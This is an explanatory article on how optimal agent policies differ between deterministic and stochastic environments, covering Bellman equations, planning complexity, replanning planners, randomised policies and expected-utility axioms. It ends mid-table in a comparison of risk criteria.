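# Optimal agents in deterministic and stochastic environments, and the definition of a general-purpose agent

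## Agents, environments and what randomness means here

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it has observed so far, and its environment is whatever responds to those actions. A deterministic environment responds in one fixed way, as in a sliding-tile puzzle, where sliding a tile has the same result every time. A stochastic environment involves chance, as in backgammon, where a player can know the rules completely and still not know the next roll. The difference matters for deciding which way of acting is best and for defining a general-purpose agent, meaning one that does well across a broad range of environments or goals.

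Most formal work on the subject belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how agents learn from a numerical reward.

### The loop of action, observation and reward

An agent and its environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well things are going. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate this with a game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. The guess is the action and the fallen coins are the observation. The reward is one dollar if the guess is correct, since the player wins both coins, and zero otherwise. If the coins are fair, one head shows half the time, and no heads and two heads each show a quarter of the time, so the best rule is to guess 1 in every round.

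Legg and Hutter wanted a framework that would fit any agent, including agents that understand no language. They used a reward because a signal of success is about the simplest message an agent can receive. The environment issues the reward, so changing the task means changing the environment. Doing well at many tasks is therefore the same as doing well in many environments, at least for tasks that a reward can express.

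The history is the full sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history. A policy need not be simple, or even computable (Legg and Hutter allow for a human pushing buttons on a keyboard). Theorists usually treat the agent and its policy as the same thing.

A policy selects an action a given a history h, and an environment responds with an observation and reward, written together as e. A stochastic environment μ is a conditional probability distribution, μ(e | h, a), which assigns a probability to every possible e. A deterministic environment is a function, e = μ(h, a), so the history and action allow only one result. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), treats deterministic environments as the special case of stochastic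 ones in which a single e always has probability 1, given the history and action. Other stochastic environments are not deterministic, and much of the subject concerns whether they can still be treated as if they were.

A deterministic environment can respond differently to the same action at different times. For example, a lamp that lights on every third press of its switch is deterministic, because the number of earlier presses, which is part of the history, determines whether the next press lights it.

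### Value and discounting

A policy π and an environment μ together assign a probability to every possible history. This probability is the product of the probabilities of each action under π and each response under μ, given everything that came before it. If both π and μ are deterministic, a single history has probability 1 and the total reward is a fixed number. If either involves chance, the total reward is a random variable, and we must choose which feature of its distribution to use when comparing policies.

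The usual choice is the average. The value of a policy in an environment is its expected total reward: the total along each possible history, weighted by the probability of that history. An endless stream of rewards can add up to infinity, so theorists commonly discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(π, μ) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + … ]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards and E is the expectation over histories.

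Which of two agents is better can depend on the discount factor γ, even when nothing is random. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, compares an agent that gets a reward of 0.5 at every step with one that averages 0.1 for 90 steps, while it searches for the best behaviour, and then gets 1 at every step. The first agent leads by 50 to 19 after 100 steps but trails by 500 to 919 after 1,000. With discounting, the second agent does better only if γ is above the 90th root of 4/9, or about 0.991.

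One can also read γ as the probability that the process continues after each step, as *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does. On this reading, the effective planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 20 steps for γ = 0.95. A discounted problem in a deterministic environment is therefore equivalent to an undiscounted problem that ends at a random time. Legg and Hutter avoid γ, arguing that for any fixed horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. They admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so the sum stays finite without a discount.

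### States, and environments without them

A rule that covers every possible history is unwieldy, so most practical work assumes something simpler. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent observes a state, and what comes next depends only on that state and the agent's action. An MDP can be deterministic or stochastic. The modeller partly chooses what counts as the state. One frame of a video game does not show which way a ball is moving, but Leike notes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that most Atari games become deterministic MDPs when one combines the previous four frames into a single observation.

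Often the agent cannot observe the full state. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the state changes as in an MDP, but the agent receives only an observation whose probability depends on the state. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) traces the model to work by Åström in 1965. Its example is an online shop that can see the items in a customer's cart but not everything relevant to what the customer will do. A single observation may be ambiguous, so the agent has to rely on its history. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses the same model for agents that must handle many different homes, offices and tasks. *AIXIjs* (Aslanides) also describes the general problem this way, with a hidden state that the agent observes only through incomplete and noisy signals.

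Universal agent theory, the study of agents meant to succeed in practically any environment, starts from histories alone. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that an agent for such a wide range of environments cannot rely on simplifying assumptions such as the Markov property. Gazi and colleagues point out that one can still always get an MDP by taking the entire history as the state. This MDP is not very helpful, since the history keeps growing and the agent never encounters the same state twice.

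Legg and Hutter still require that a computer be able to calculate the environment's probabilities, because otherwise nobody could run a test in it, even in principle. The environment can involve chance, since only the probabilities have to be computable. For example, a program can assign each coin toss a probability of one half of coming up heads, even though no program can print a typical endless sequence of tosses.

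### Random, unknown and hidden

"Uncertainty" covers several conditions that are easy to confuse. Zhu separates whether the agent can observe the state from whether it knows the dynamics (the rule by which the state changes), and treats random noise as a further factor that may be present in either case.

Noise alone can make an environment unpredictable. In the two-coins game, a player who knows that the coins are fair knows everything there is to know about the environment, and sees both coins after every toss. The player still cannot predict the next toss, and more experience would not help.

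Legg retells an example of Hutter's under the name "Heaven and Hell". An agent must open one of two unmarked doors and cannot go back. Behind one door it receives plentiful reward forever, and behind the other it never receives any. Both possible environments are deterministic, since each door has one fixed result, but the agent does not know which environment it is in. It finds out as soon as it opens a door, when it is too late to choose the other.

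(The two conditions can also occur together. If the coins have an unknown bias, the player faces both chance and ignorance, and only the ignorance shrinks with practice. Guessing 2 becomes the best rule if each coin lands heads more than two thirds of the time, and it may take many rounds to find out whether it does.)

Hidden state is a separate difficulty. *State-Free Deterministic Policies*, a page from an older survey of reinforcement learning, describes an agent trying to get from an office to a printer. When it leaves the office, it may well end up in one of two places that both look like "hall" but call for different actions. Even if the agent had a perfect map and its movements never failed from the hall onwards, it would still have trouble, because the map does not show which of the two places it is in.

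The printer environment is stochastic by the definition given earlier, however reliable the movements, because the same history and action can lead to two different observations. The agent cannot tell which hall it is in because chance determined which one it reached. If the agent knew the map, and its starting point and every movement were certain, it could work out the hall from its past actions, and the state would not really be hidden.

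Researchers often call the randomness of the coins *aleatoric* uncertainty and the ignorance at the doors *epistemic* uncertainty. Confusing the two causes practical problems, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes a well-known one. To encourage exploration, designers sometimes reward an agent for encountering things it predicts badly, on the assumption that it still has something to learn about them. If the environment contains a television showing random noise, the agent's predictions of the screen never improve, so it may attend to the noise and neglect everything else.

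Mathematically, however, an agent's ignorance of its environment can be turned into randomness within the environment. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) does this for an agent that does not know which MDP it faces. Each episode begins by randomly selecting one of the MDPs that fit the agent's experience, and the agent never sees which. The identity of the MDP becomes a hidden state within a single larger environment. Similarly, in the door example, if a fair coin decides where heaven is and the agent is not told the result, the two deterministic environments merge into one stochastic environment, called a mixture, in which the first door leads to heaven with probability one half. The expected value is the same whether that probability describes a physical coin or the agent's ignorance. It is much less obvious whether any stochastic environment can, conversely, be broken up into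 deterministic ones.

### Two questions and a ledge

How does the best policy change when an environment goes from deterministic to stochastic? Could we define a general-purpose agent by its performance in deterministic environments alone?

Deterministic environments are easier to handle mathematically, and many of the "random" environments that people run on computers are in fact deterministic, because their randomness comes from a pseudo-random number generator. In *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander and Pedersen (2021) observe that practitioners routinely use all four combinations of deterministic or stochastic agents with deterministic or stochastic environments, whereas most of the theory assumes that both are stochastic. Hardly anyone had checked whether the choice matters, and Alexander and Pedersen's analysis suggests that it might make a significant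 difference.

Any answer depends on what "doing well" across many environments means. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike states the general problem as finding a policy that maximises expected reward in any environment of a given class. This statement is deliberately vague, because a policy can gain reward in one environment by losing it in another. One kind of definition averages over environments. Legg and Hutter score an agent by its expected reward over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) restates the result that no agent scores higher than AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can run. A second kind requires eventual optimality, meaning that in every environment of the class the policy's shortfall against the best possible policy goes to zero over time. A third kind is based on goals. *General agents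 contain world models* (2025) counts an agent as general if its regret (its shortfall against the best policy) stays within a bound over a large set of simple goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends this framework to agents that randomise and environments that they only partly observe.

A choice between two paths is enough to make both questions concrete. An agent has to cross a mountain once. The ledge path pays 10 if the agent keeps its footing and 0 if it slips, and it slips with probability q. The road pays 7 for certain. As an environment, with the empty history left out:

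μ(10 | ledge) = 1 − q,  μ(0 | ledge) = q,  μ(7 | road) = 1

The environment is deterministic if q is 0 or 1, and stochastic if q is anywhere in between. The agent may know q or have to learn it by walking. It may also be that the outcome is determined by whether there is ice on the ledge that morning, which the agent can't see from the fork.

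## The best policy when the environment is known

If the agent on the mountain knows q, it can calculate the best policy without learning anything more. So can any agent that knows the full rule μ by which its environment responds. Researchers call this planning, and their main tool for it is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman.

### The Bellman equation

The equation rates an action by the reward it brings now plus the value of the position it leads to. In a deterministic MDP, let r(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, and let f(s, a) be the state that follows. Write V*(s) for the highest value that any policy can achieve from s. Then

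V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ V*(f(s, a)) ]

In a stochastic MDP, several states may follow, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of each. The equation becomes

V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible successors s′, and r(s, a) now stands for the expected reward of the step. An average over successors has replaced the value of the one successor. A policy is optimal if it always takes an action that achieves the maximum.

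The maximum has to be outside the sum because the agent picks an action before it knows how chance will turn out. But V*(s′) contains another maximum, because the agent chooses again after it sees s′. Calculating an optimal policy therefore alternates between averaging over possible next states and choosing the best action in each one.

If the problem ends after a fixed number of steps, one can work backwards from the last step, where only the immediate reward counts. If it never ends, one can start with any guess for V*, put it into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.95, about 45 passes cut the error to a tenth of its original size or less.

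The equation can also be written with the whole history in place of the state, as Orseau and Ring (2012) do in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*. The value of an action after a given history is then the expected payoff of the next observation plus the value of the best action after the resulting history.

The agent takes only one step on the mountain, so the equation reduces to comparing two numbers. The ledge is worth 10(1 − q) and the road is worth 7. The ledge is better when q is below 0.3, the road is better when q is above 0.3, and the two are equal at 0.3. A little randomness changes the value of the best policy without changing the policy. At q = 0.2 the agent should still take the ledge, but it can expect only 8, compared with 10 at q = 0.

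In a deterministic environment, the agent can find the best policy by ranking the possible total rewards, but in a stochastic one it also has to know how far apart they are. If the ledge is certain to hold, the agent only has to know that its reward is larger than the road's, whether that reward is 10 or 1,000. If the ledge may fail, the size of the reward matters. With 1,000 at the far end, the ledge would be the better choice up to q = 0.993.

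### When a fixed plan is enough

In a deterministic environment with a known start, the agent can work out every observation in advance. If its policy does not randomise, its first action determines the first response, which determines the second action, and so on. The agent could write these actions down as a list and carry them out without observing anything, with the same result. The best fixed plan is therefore as good as the best policy, and a planner can search through sequences of actions without planning for alternative observations.

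A fixed plan may no longer be optimal when the environment is random. Suppose an agent is placed in a red room or a blue room with equal probability. Only the left door leads onward in the red room, and only the right door does in the blue room. A policy that chooses the door based on the room's colour always gets the agent through, while a fixed plan uses the same door in either room and succeeds half the time.

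Now put k such rooms in a row, with a new draw for each, and let one wrong door end the attempt. The policy that looks still always succeeds, but a fixed plan succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵏ. For ten rooms that is 1 in 1,024. No amount of computing power improves on this, because every list of ten doors has the same chance. (The gap is much smaller if a wrong door only forfeits that room's reward. The fixed plan then collects half the rewards on average.)

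In a random environment, fixed plans are inadequate only when the agent observes something in time to affect a choice. On the mountain, the agent makes its only choice before it observes anything, so the best policy is a fixed plan, which for q above 0.3 is "take the road". If the agent could see from the fork whether there was ice on the ledge, it would take the road when there was ice and the ledge otherwise, for an expected reward of 10(1 − q) + 7q, or 10 − 3q. At q = 0.3 that is 9.1, compared with 7 for an agent that has to choose without looking.

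*Probabilistic Planning via Heuristic Forward Search and Weighted Model Counting* (Domshlak and Hoffmann, 2007) gives a planning algorithm for agents that receive no observations. Both the starting state and the effects of actions may be uncertain. The solution is a single sequence of actions that reaches the goal with high enough probability, and it often has to include actions that turn out to be unnecessary. For example, suppose each push has a one in ten chance of opening a sticky lock, and further pushes do no harm. An agent that can see whether the lock has opened stops after ten pushes on average, while one that cannot needs 44 pushes in its plan to be 99% sure of opening it.

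### What randomness does to the cost of planning

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, examined how hard it is to compute an optimal policy. If the agent observes the full state, a computer can find the optimal policy in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. This holds for stochastic MDPs as well as deterministic ones, whether the problem ends, uses discounting or is scored by its long-run average.

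The deterministic and stochastic problems differ in how much parallel processing can speed them up. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the stochastic problem is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, so highly parallel algorithms for it most likely do not exist. They also showed that the deterministic versions can be solved very fast in parallel.

Roughly, the reason is that when transitions are deterministic, we can build long routes by joining shorter ones. Suppose we know the best total reward for getting from each state to each other state in exactly eight steps. To find the same totals for sixteen steps, we try every possible midpoint and join two eight-step routes there, and separate processors can do this for all pairs of states at once. Ten rounds of doubling take us from one step to 1,024. With random transitions we can't choose a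 midpoint, because the agent could be in any of many states by then, and the best way to continue may differ from one to the next.

Hidden state makes planning much harder. The partially observed problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that unlimited computation beforehand would probably not help either, since the agent would still have no efficient way of acting optimally once it started. Taking away observations altogether makes the problem somewhat easier, namely NP-complete, the level of many well-known puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. (The best policy is also worse, of course, because the agent can only follow a fixed plan.)

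Settling for a policy small enough to write down does not help much either. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* (2000), even calculating the expected reward of a given small policy in a partially observed problem is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. Finding the best small policy is harder still.

A polynomial-time algorithm can also still be slow, because its running time is measured against a problem size that includes a list of all the states. A description with 30 yes-or-no facts, such as whether each door is open, allows more than a billion states. In a deterministic problem, one can often consider only the small fraction of states on the way to the goal, but in a stochastic problem, a complete policy must specify an action for every state that chance might lead to.

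### Planning as if nothing were random

One way to act in a stochastic environment is to plan as if it were deterministic, and replan when something unexpected happens. The best-known planner of this kind is FF-Replan (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007). It first "determinises" the problem, replacing each action that has random effects with one or more actions that have fixed effects. A fast deterministic planner called FF then finds a plan to reach the goal. FF-Replan follows this plan until it reaches a state that the plan did not predict, and then calls FF again from that state.

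Yoon and his colleagues tried two ways of making the problem deterministic. One keeps only a single outcome of each action, usually the most likely. The other turns every possible outcome into a separate action, as though the agent could choose which outcome occurs. Neither method uses the probabilities after this conversion.

FF-Replan looks for a short route to a goal rather than maximising reward, but we can apply the same two conversions to the ledge. If we keep every outcome, the ledge becomes two actions, "cross safely" for 10 and "slip" for 0. The planner chooses the first because 10 is more than 7, whether q is 0.01 or 0.99. It avoids the ledge only at q = 1, when a safe crossing is impossible. As q approaches 1, the agent earns nearly 7 less on average than it would by taking the road, and replanning cannot help after a slip.

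Keeping only the most likely outcome works better here. The agent takes the ledge as long as q is below one half, so it chooses wrongly only when q is between 0.3 and 0.5, and by at most 2. But this conversion can fail in another way. One travel problem in Yoon and colleagues' tests requires a "complete" action that rarely works but can be repeated any number of times. The most likely outcome is failure, so the simplified problem, which keeps only that outcome, has no solution. This version of FF-Replan never reached the goal in 30 attempts, while the version that keeps every outcome reached it every time.

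This crude method worked surprisingly well. The single-outcome version won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition, in 2004, against entries that mostly reasoned explicitly about probabilities. Yoon and colleagues later ran the all-outcomes version on the problems from the 2006 competition, and it beat the official winner. It had the highest success rate in five of the nine domains and never ranked below second.

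Both versions did well on the many problems in which a failed action does no lasting harm. For example, a dropped block lands on the table and the agent picks it up again. They did badly on a 2004 driving problem in which only one of two routes has spare tyres, so a flat tyre on the other can leave the agent stranded for good. Each reached the goal in 7 of 30 attempts, whereas the best entrant did so in all 30. On a similar problem in 2006, the all-outcomes version succeeded in 82% of attempts, but Yoon and his co-authors found that many of the new instances did not require a careful choice of route, and that the planner had apparently been lucky in the others. They concluded that most competition problems did not test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty.

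Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, asked which problems do. They called a problem "probabilistically interesting" if a planner loses information it needs by determinising the problem. A blog post, *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), explains their conditions in plain language. There must be more than one path to the goal, and the agent's choice must affect which one it takes. There must also be a dead end, a state from which the agent can never reach the goal. The agent must be able to make a dead end less likely by choosing one action over another when both might still lead to the goal. The ledge meets these conditions if the goal is to reach the other side and slipping is the dead end.

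In an example by Thiébaux and Little, a person is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen down. The person can call for help and use the ladder once someone puts it back, which takes two actions and always works. Climbing down without the ladder takes only one action, but in the version they wrote for the 2008 competition, it carries a 40% chance of a fatal fall. Both of FF-Replan's conversions favour the climb because the plan is shorter and a safe landing is both a possible outcome and the most likely one.

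Another conversion gets this example right. It makes a separate action of each outcome, as before, but gives an outcome of probability p a weight of −log p. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the plan with the lowest total weight is the single course of events most likely to reach the goal. The ladder has a weight of 0 and the climb about 0.51. The blog post adds that this method is still suboptimal on many other problems, and it is easy to construct one. Suppose one action reaches the goal with probability 0.5. Another leads to each of two rooms with probability 0.4, and from either room the agent is certain to reach the goal. The second action succeeds 80% of the time, but the method picks the first because it compares 0.5 with each 0.4 separately instead of with their sum.

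Even without dead ends, surprises can lead to many extra actions. *POrTAL* (2025), which presents a newer planner influenced by FF-Replan, gives the example of a robot looking for a cup that may be on a desk or on a kitchen table. The robot should check the table on its way to the desk. FF-Replan would generally go straight to the desk and then have to come back if the cup was not there. The robot finds the cup either way, so the success rate would not reflect the extra travel. Similarly, in Yoon and colleagues' 2006 results, a competing planner needed about half as many actions as FF-Replan on block-stacking problems.

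Hindsight optimisation, which Yoon and his co-authors proposed as an improvement, is less optimistic because it draws outcomes at random. The planner draws the results of all future random events, finds the best plan for that one future, and records the plan's first action. It repeats this for many futures and takes the most common first action. On the ledge, this gives the same choice as keeping the most likely outcome, because the ledge is best in a fraction 1 − q of the futures and so wins the vote up to q = 0.5. The vote counts every future equally, regardless of how much the agent could gain or lose in it.

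We can fix this by averaging the rewards instead of the votes, but the planner still chooses its actions in each imagined future as if it knew how chance events would turn out. Suppose the agent can take 7 now, or enter a booth and win 10 if it calls a coin toss correctly. In each imagined future the planner knows how the coin will land, so the best plan is to enter and call it correctly. Averaged over futures, the booth appears to be worth 10, but it is worth only 5 because the agent has to call before it sees the coin. The error comes from taking the maximum inside the average, whereas the Bellman equation takes it outside. *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight* (Yoon, Fern and colleagues, 2008) reports that a planner based on this idea still outperformed FF-Replan on many problems, but also gives examples where it goes wrong.

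### When the agent itself must randomise

A known MDP with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that does not randomise, even if the environment is random. An agent that mixes several actions gets the average of their values, which is never higher than the largest of them. An agent therefore does at least as well by always taking the best action. If two actions tie, it can pick either by any fixed rule.

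The same argument works without states. Imagine that the agent tosses all the coins it will ever need before it starts, and writes down what it will do after each possible history. It has then drawn one deterministic policy from a collection of them, and the value of the randomised policy is the average over the collection. At least one member must do as well as the average. This assumes that the aim is the highest expected reward and that the agent can use its whole history. It also assumes that the environment responds only to what the agent does, and not to the probabilities with which it might have done something else. (An agent that does not know its environment may find random actions useful for learning about it, but that is another matter.)

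*Agents without memory.* A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current observation alone. Cifuentes gives an example with three states, s₁, s₂ and s₃, and two actions, a and b. The agent starts in s₁ and wants to reach s₃. It must take one action in s₁ and the other in s₂, but these two states look identical. A deterministic memoryless policy takes the same action in both, so it never reaches s₃. A policy that picks a or b with equal probability each time reaches s₃ with probability 1.

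Each action in each state of this environment has one certain result. The agent needs randomness only because it has no memory. If it could remember even whether it had already moved, it could take the right action first and the other one second. The random policy is also slower. If a wrong action leaves the agent where it is, the random policy takes four steps on average, compared with two for an agent that remembers. The argument about tossing coins in advance fails here because the agent tosses a new coin on each visit. Even if all the tosses were made in advance, the agent's actions could differ between two visits that look the same, which is impossible for a deterministic policy without memory.

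*Memory that the environment can alter.* Orseau and Ring consider an agent whose memory is part of its environment, as any real agent's memory is. They construct an environment that overwrites the agent's memory after every step. On the first two steps, the environment gives no reward and leaves the memory in the same blank state, but it records the agent's second action. From then on, the agent gets a reward of 1 for any action except that one. If the agent repeats that action, it gets no reward and the environment resets its memory to the blank state.

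A deterministic agent always does the same thing when its memory is in the same state. On the third step it therefore repeats its second action, gets nothing, and has its memory reset, and this goes on forever. An agent that chooses uniformly at random does something different a good part of the time. With two actions it earns 1/2 per step on average. (Orseau and Ring give the average as 1/|A| for |A| actions, which is correct for two. Their construction actually yields 1 − 1/|A|, so the advantage of randomising grows with the number of actions.)

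The agent can do better than choosing uniformly. Suppose it takes a with probability 0.99 when its memory is blank, and always takes b when its memory shows that it has just been rewarded. Its second action will almost certainly be a. Eventually it takes b from the blank state, is rewarded, and then keeps taking b and being rewarded at every step. Its long-run average is above 0.99. Raising the probability of a to 0.999 increases the average further, but if the probability is exactly 1, the policy is deterministic and gets no reward. There is therefore no best policy, although some policies have averages arbitrarily close to 1.

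This environment is also deterministic. A pseudo-random number generator would not necessarily help the agent, because the generator has to store its current position somewhere. If the environment also resets that position, the generator produces the same number again.

Orseau and Ring compare their result to the need for mixed (randomised) strategies in game theory. In the standard example, matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and the agent wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they don't. If the agent's program is deterministic and the other player has read it before the game, the other player can predict which side the agent will show and win every round. If the agent instead shows each side with probability one half, it breaks even on average whatever the other player does.

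An agent doesn't need to randomise against an opponent that plays by a fixed rule the agent knows, because that opponent is part of the environment. Against someone who shows heads 60% of the time, always showing heads wins 60% of rounds, while copying the opponent's proportions wins only 52%. Nor does the agent need to randomise against an opponent that predicts its next move from its past moves, as long as it knows how the prediction works. If the prediction involves no chance, the agent can calculate it and win every round.

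The move of a player who has read the agent's program depends on the agent's policy, not only on its actions. The function μ(e | h, a) can't represent this dependence, so strictly speaking this player lies outside the framework of known environments. Randomising helps the agent only because the player can't predict the agent's coin flips. If it could, the agent would again lose every round.

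## How policies are ranked when outcomes are random

So far the best policy has been the one with the highest expected total reward. In a known deterministic environment, any criterion that prefers more reward selects the same policy. When outcomes are random, reasonable criteria can disagree, so we have to choose one before we can say which policy is best.

### Order and distance

In a deterministic environment, each policy that does not randomise leads to a single history, so ranking the histories by preference also ranks these policies. Cubing every total reward, or replacing the totals with their ranks, would not change which policy is best. Scores that are meaningful only for their order are called *ordinal* utilities.

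(The rescaling has to apply to the total. A policy that earns 3 and then 3 again beats one that earns 5 and then 0, by 6 to 5. If we cube each reward before adding, it loses by 54 to 125.)

A ranking by average utility can change even when the order of the individual utilities does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares a gamble between utilities of 2 and 4 with a gamble between 0 and 5, all at even odds. The averages are 3 and 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four utilities in the same order but changes the averages to 3 and 5, so the second gamble now ranks higher. Similarly, in the mountain example at q = 0.2, the ledge is worth 8 on average and the road 7, but if we take square roots of the rewards first, the ledge averages 2.53 and the road 2.65. The only rescalings guaranteed to preserve every ranking of averages are the positive linear ones,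 which multiply all the utilities by the same positive number and may add a constant. Utilities that are fixed up to such a rescaling are called *cardinal*. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, since they differ only in their zero and the size of a degree.

We can measure how far apart two outcomes are for someone by looking at which gambles they would accept. In the Encyclopedia's example, a person choosing a holiday destination prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose this person is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.

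We can use the ledge for the same purpose by varying q until the agent is indifferent between the two paths. If that happens at q = 0.3, the agent values a reward of 7 at 0.7, on a scale where a reward of 0 has value 0 and a reward of 10 has value 1. A more cautious agent might be indifferent at q = 0.13, and so value the 7 at 0.87. Both agents take the ledge when it is certain to hold (q = 0), so we could not tell them apart by their choices in that case.

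### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

This way of measuring utility assumes that the agent ranks gambles (probability distributions over outcomes) by expected utility. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences over gambles can be represented this way. Their theorem has four axioms. Here the outcomes are histories, and pA + (1 − p)C stands for a gamble that leads to A with probability p and to C otherwise.

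*Completeness* requires that, for any A and B, the agent considers A at least as good as B, or B at least as good as A, or both. *Transitivity* requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Together they put everything in a single order, which is enough to choose among finitely many certain outcomes.

Completeness is debatable. In the Encyclopedia's example, it is doubtful that an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Being indifferent between them would still count as comparing them. The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump" argument. Someone who will swap A for B and B for C, but strictly prefers A to C, will also pay a little to swap C for A. They then have what they started with, but less money.

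*Independence* requires that A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p above 0 and below 1. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that if you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin flip that gives you an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one with the same odds that gives you a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Independence makes utility linear in the probabilities, so moving one percentage point of probability from one given outcome to another always changes the utility by the same amount, whatever else the gamble contains.

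*Continuity* requires that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. This rules out outcomes that are infinitely good or bad. The Encyclopedia points out that many people who would say they would not accept any risk of death for $10 would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

By the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected u. This function is unique up to a positive linear rescaling. Maximising expected total reward is the special case in which u increases linearly with total reward.

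If we drop only the continuity axiom, we still get a kind of expected utility, but utilities become lists of numbers. We compare two lists like words in a dictionary, by the first entry in which they differ. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem establishing this result. Its main example is an agent that prefers any safe gamble to any gamble with even a tiny chance of disaster.

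If slipping off the ledge counts as a disaster, this agent takes the road whenever q is above 0, and the ledge only when q is exactly 0. For this agent, a deterministic environment is therefore a bad approximation even of an almost deterministic one. The agent is also impractical, because nearly everything we do carries some small chance of disaster, so it would choose by minute differences in risk and almost never by reward.

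### Allais's objection to independence

Independence is the most disputed of the four axioms, largely because of an example that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the Encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets. You choose between L1 and L2, and then separately between L3 and L4.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
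| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people choose L2 over L1 because they don't want to risk a sure $2,400 for an extra $100. But many of the same people choose L3 over L4, since they will probably win nothing in either case and might as well try for the larger prize. These choices violate independence. Within each pair, the last column is the same for both options, so it should not affect the choice. Without that column, L1 is the same as L3 and L2 is the same as L4.

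No utility function can produce both choices. Preferring L2 to L1 means that

0.34 u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.01 u(0)

while preferring L3 to L4 means exactly the opposite.

One could reply that the two $0 entries in the table should perhaps count as different outcomes, because winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 is more painful than winning nothing when that was likely anyway. The violation then disappears. But we could excuse almost any choice this way, and then the axiom would no longer rule anything out. For the agents discussed here, u can treat the two zeros differently if it is a function of histories, since a history records the options the agent saw and what it chose, but not if it is a function of total reward.

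Another reply is that the choices are mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, had them choose between lotteries, and let them reconsider when their choices conflicted with those axioms. Many wanted to follow the axioms and changed their choices to fit.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, modified the experiment and got a different result. They left out the implausible axioms that the earlier experiment had mixed with the standard ones, because these may have made the standard ones look better. They also let all participants revise any of their answers. About 70% of the violations they could clearly interpret were intentional, meaning that the person kept violating the axiom and in the end did not endorse it. The axioms tested included "branch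 independence", which says that changing a payoff that two lotteries share should not change your preference between them. This is the axiom at issue in Allais's example. The 70% may not hold for ordinary choices, because the experiment deliberately used lotteries in which fear of regret might lead people to violate the axioms. Still, the result makes it hard to dismiss all such violations as mistakes.

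The philosopher Lara Buchak accepts the choices as rational and weakens the axiom. In Buchak's theory, an option is worth the utility of its worst outcome plus each step up in utility to a better outcome, multiplied by r(p). Here p is the probability of doing at least that well, and the function r expresses the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p^1.2 and utility equals money, the theory gives both of Allais's choices, because L1 is worth about $2,398, just less than the sure $2,400, while L3 is worth about $661 and L4 about $658.

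### Five criteria on the ledge

Designers of agents use several criteria besides expected total reward, and some of them violate independence. We can compare five on the mountain.

The first criterion is expected total reward, as before. The second is expected utility, which averages u(total reward) for a curved function u. If u flattens as the total rises, the agent is averse to risk. The example below uses log(1 + reward). The third is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share α of outcomes, here the worst fifth. The fourth is the worst case, the lowest total with a nonzero probability. The fifth is the probability of reaching a target, here a reward of at least 9.

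| Criterion | Ledge at q = 0.2 | Road | Ledge is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total reward | 8 | 7 | q < 0.3 |
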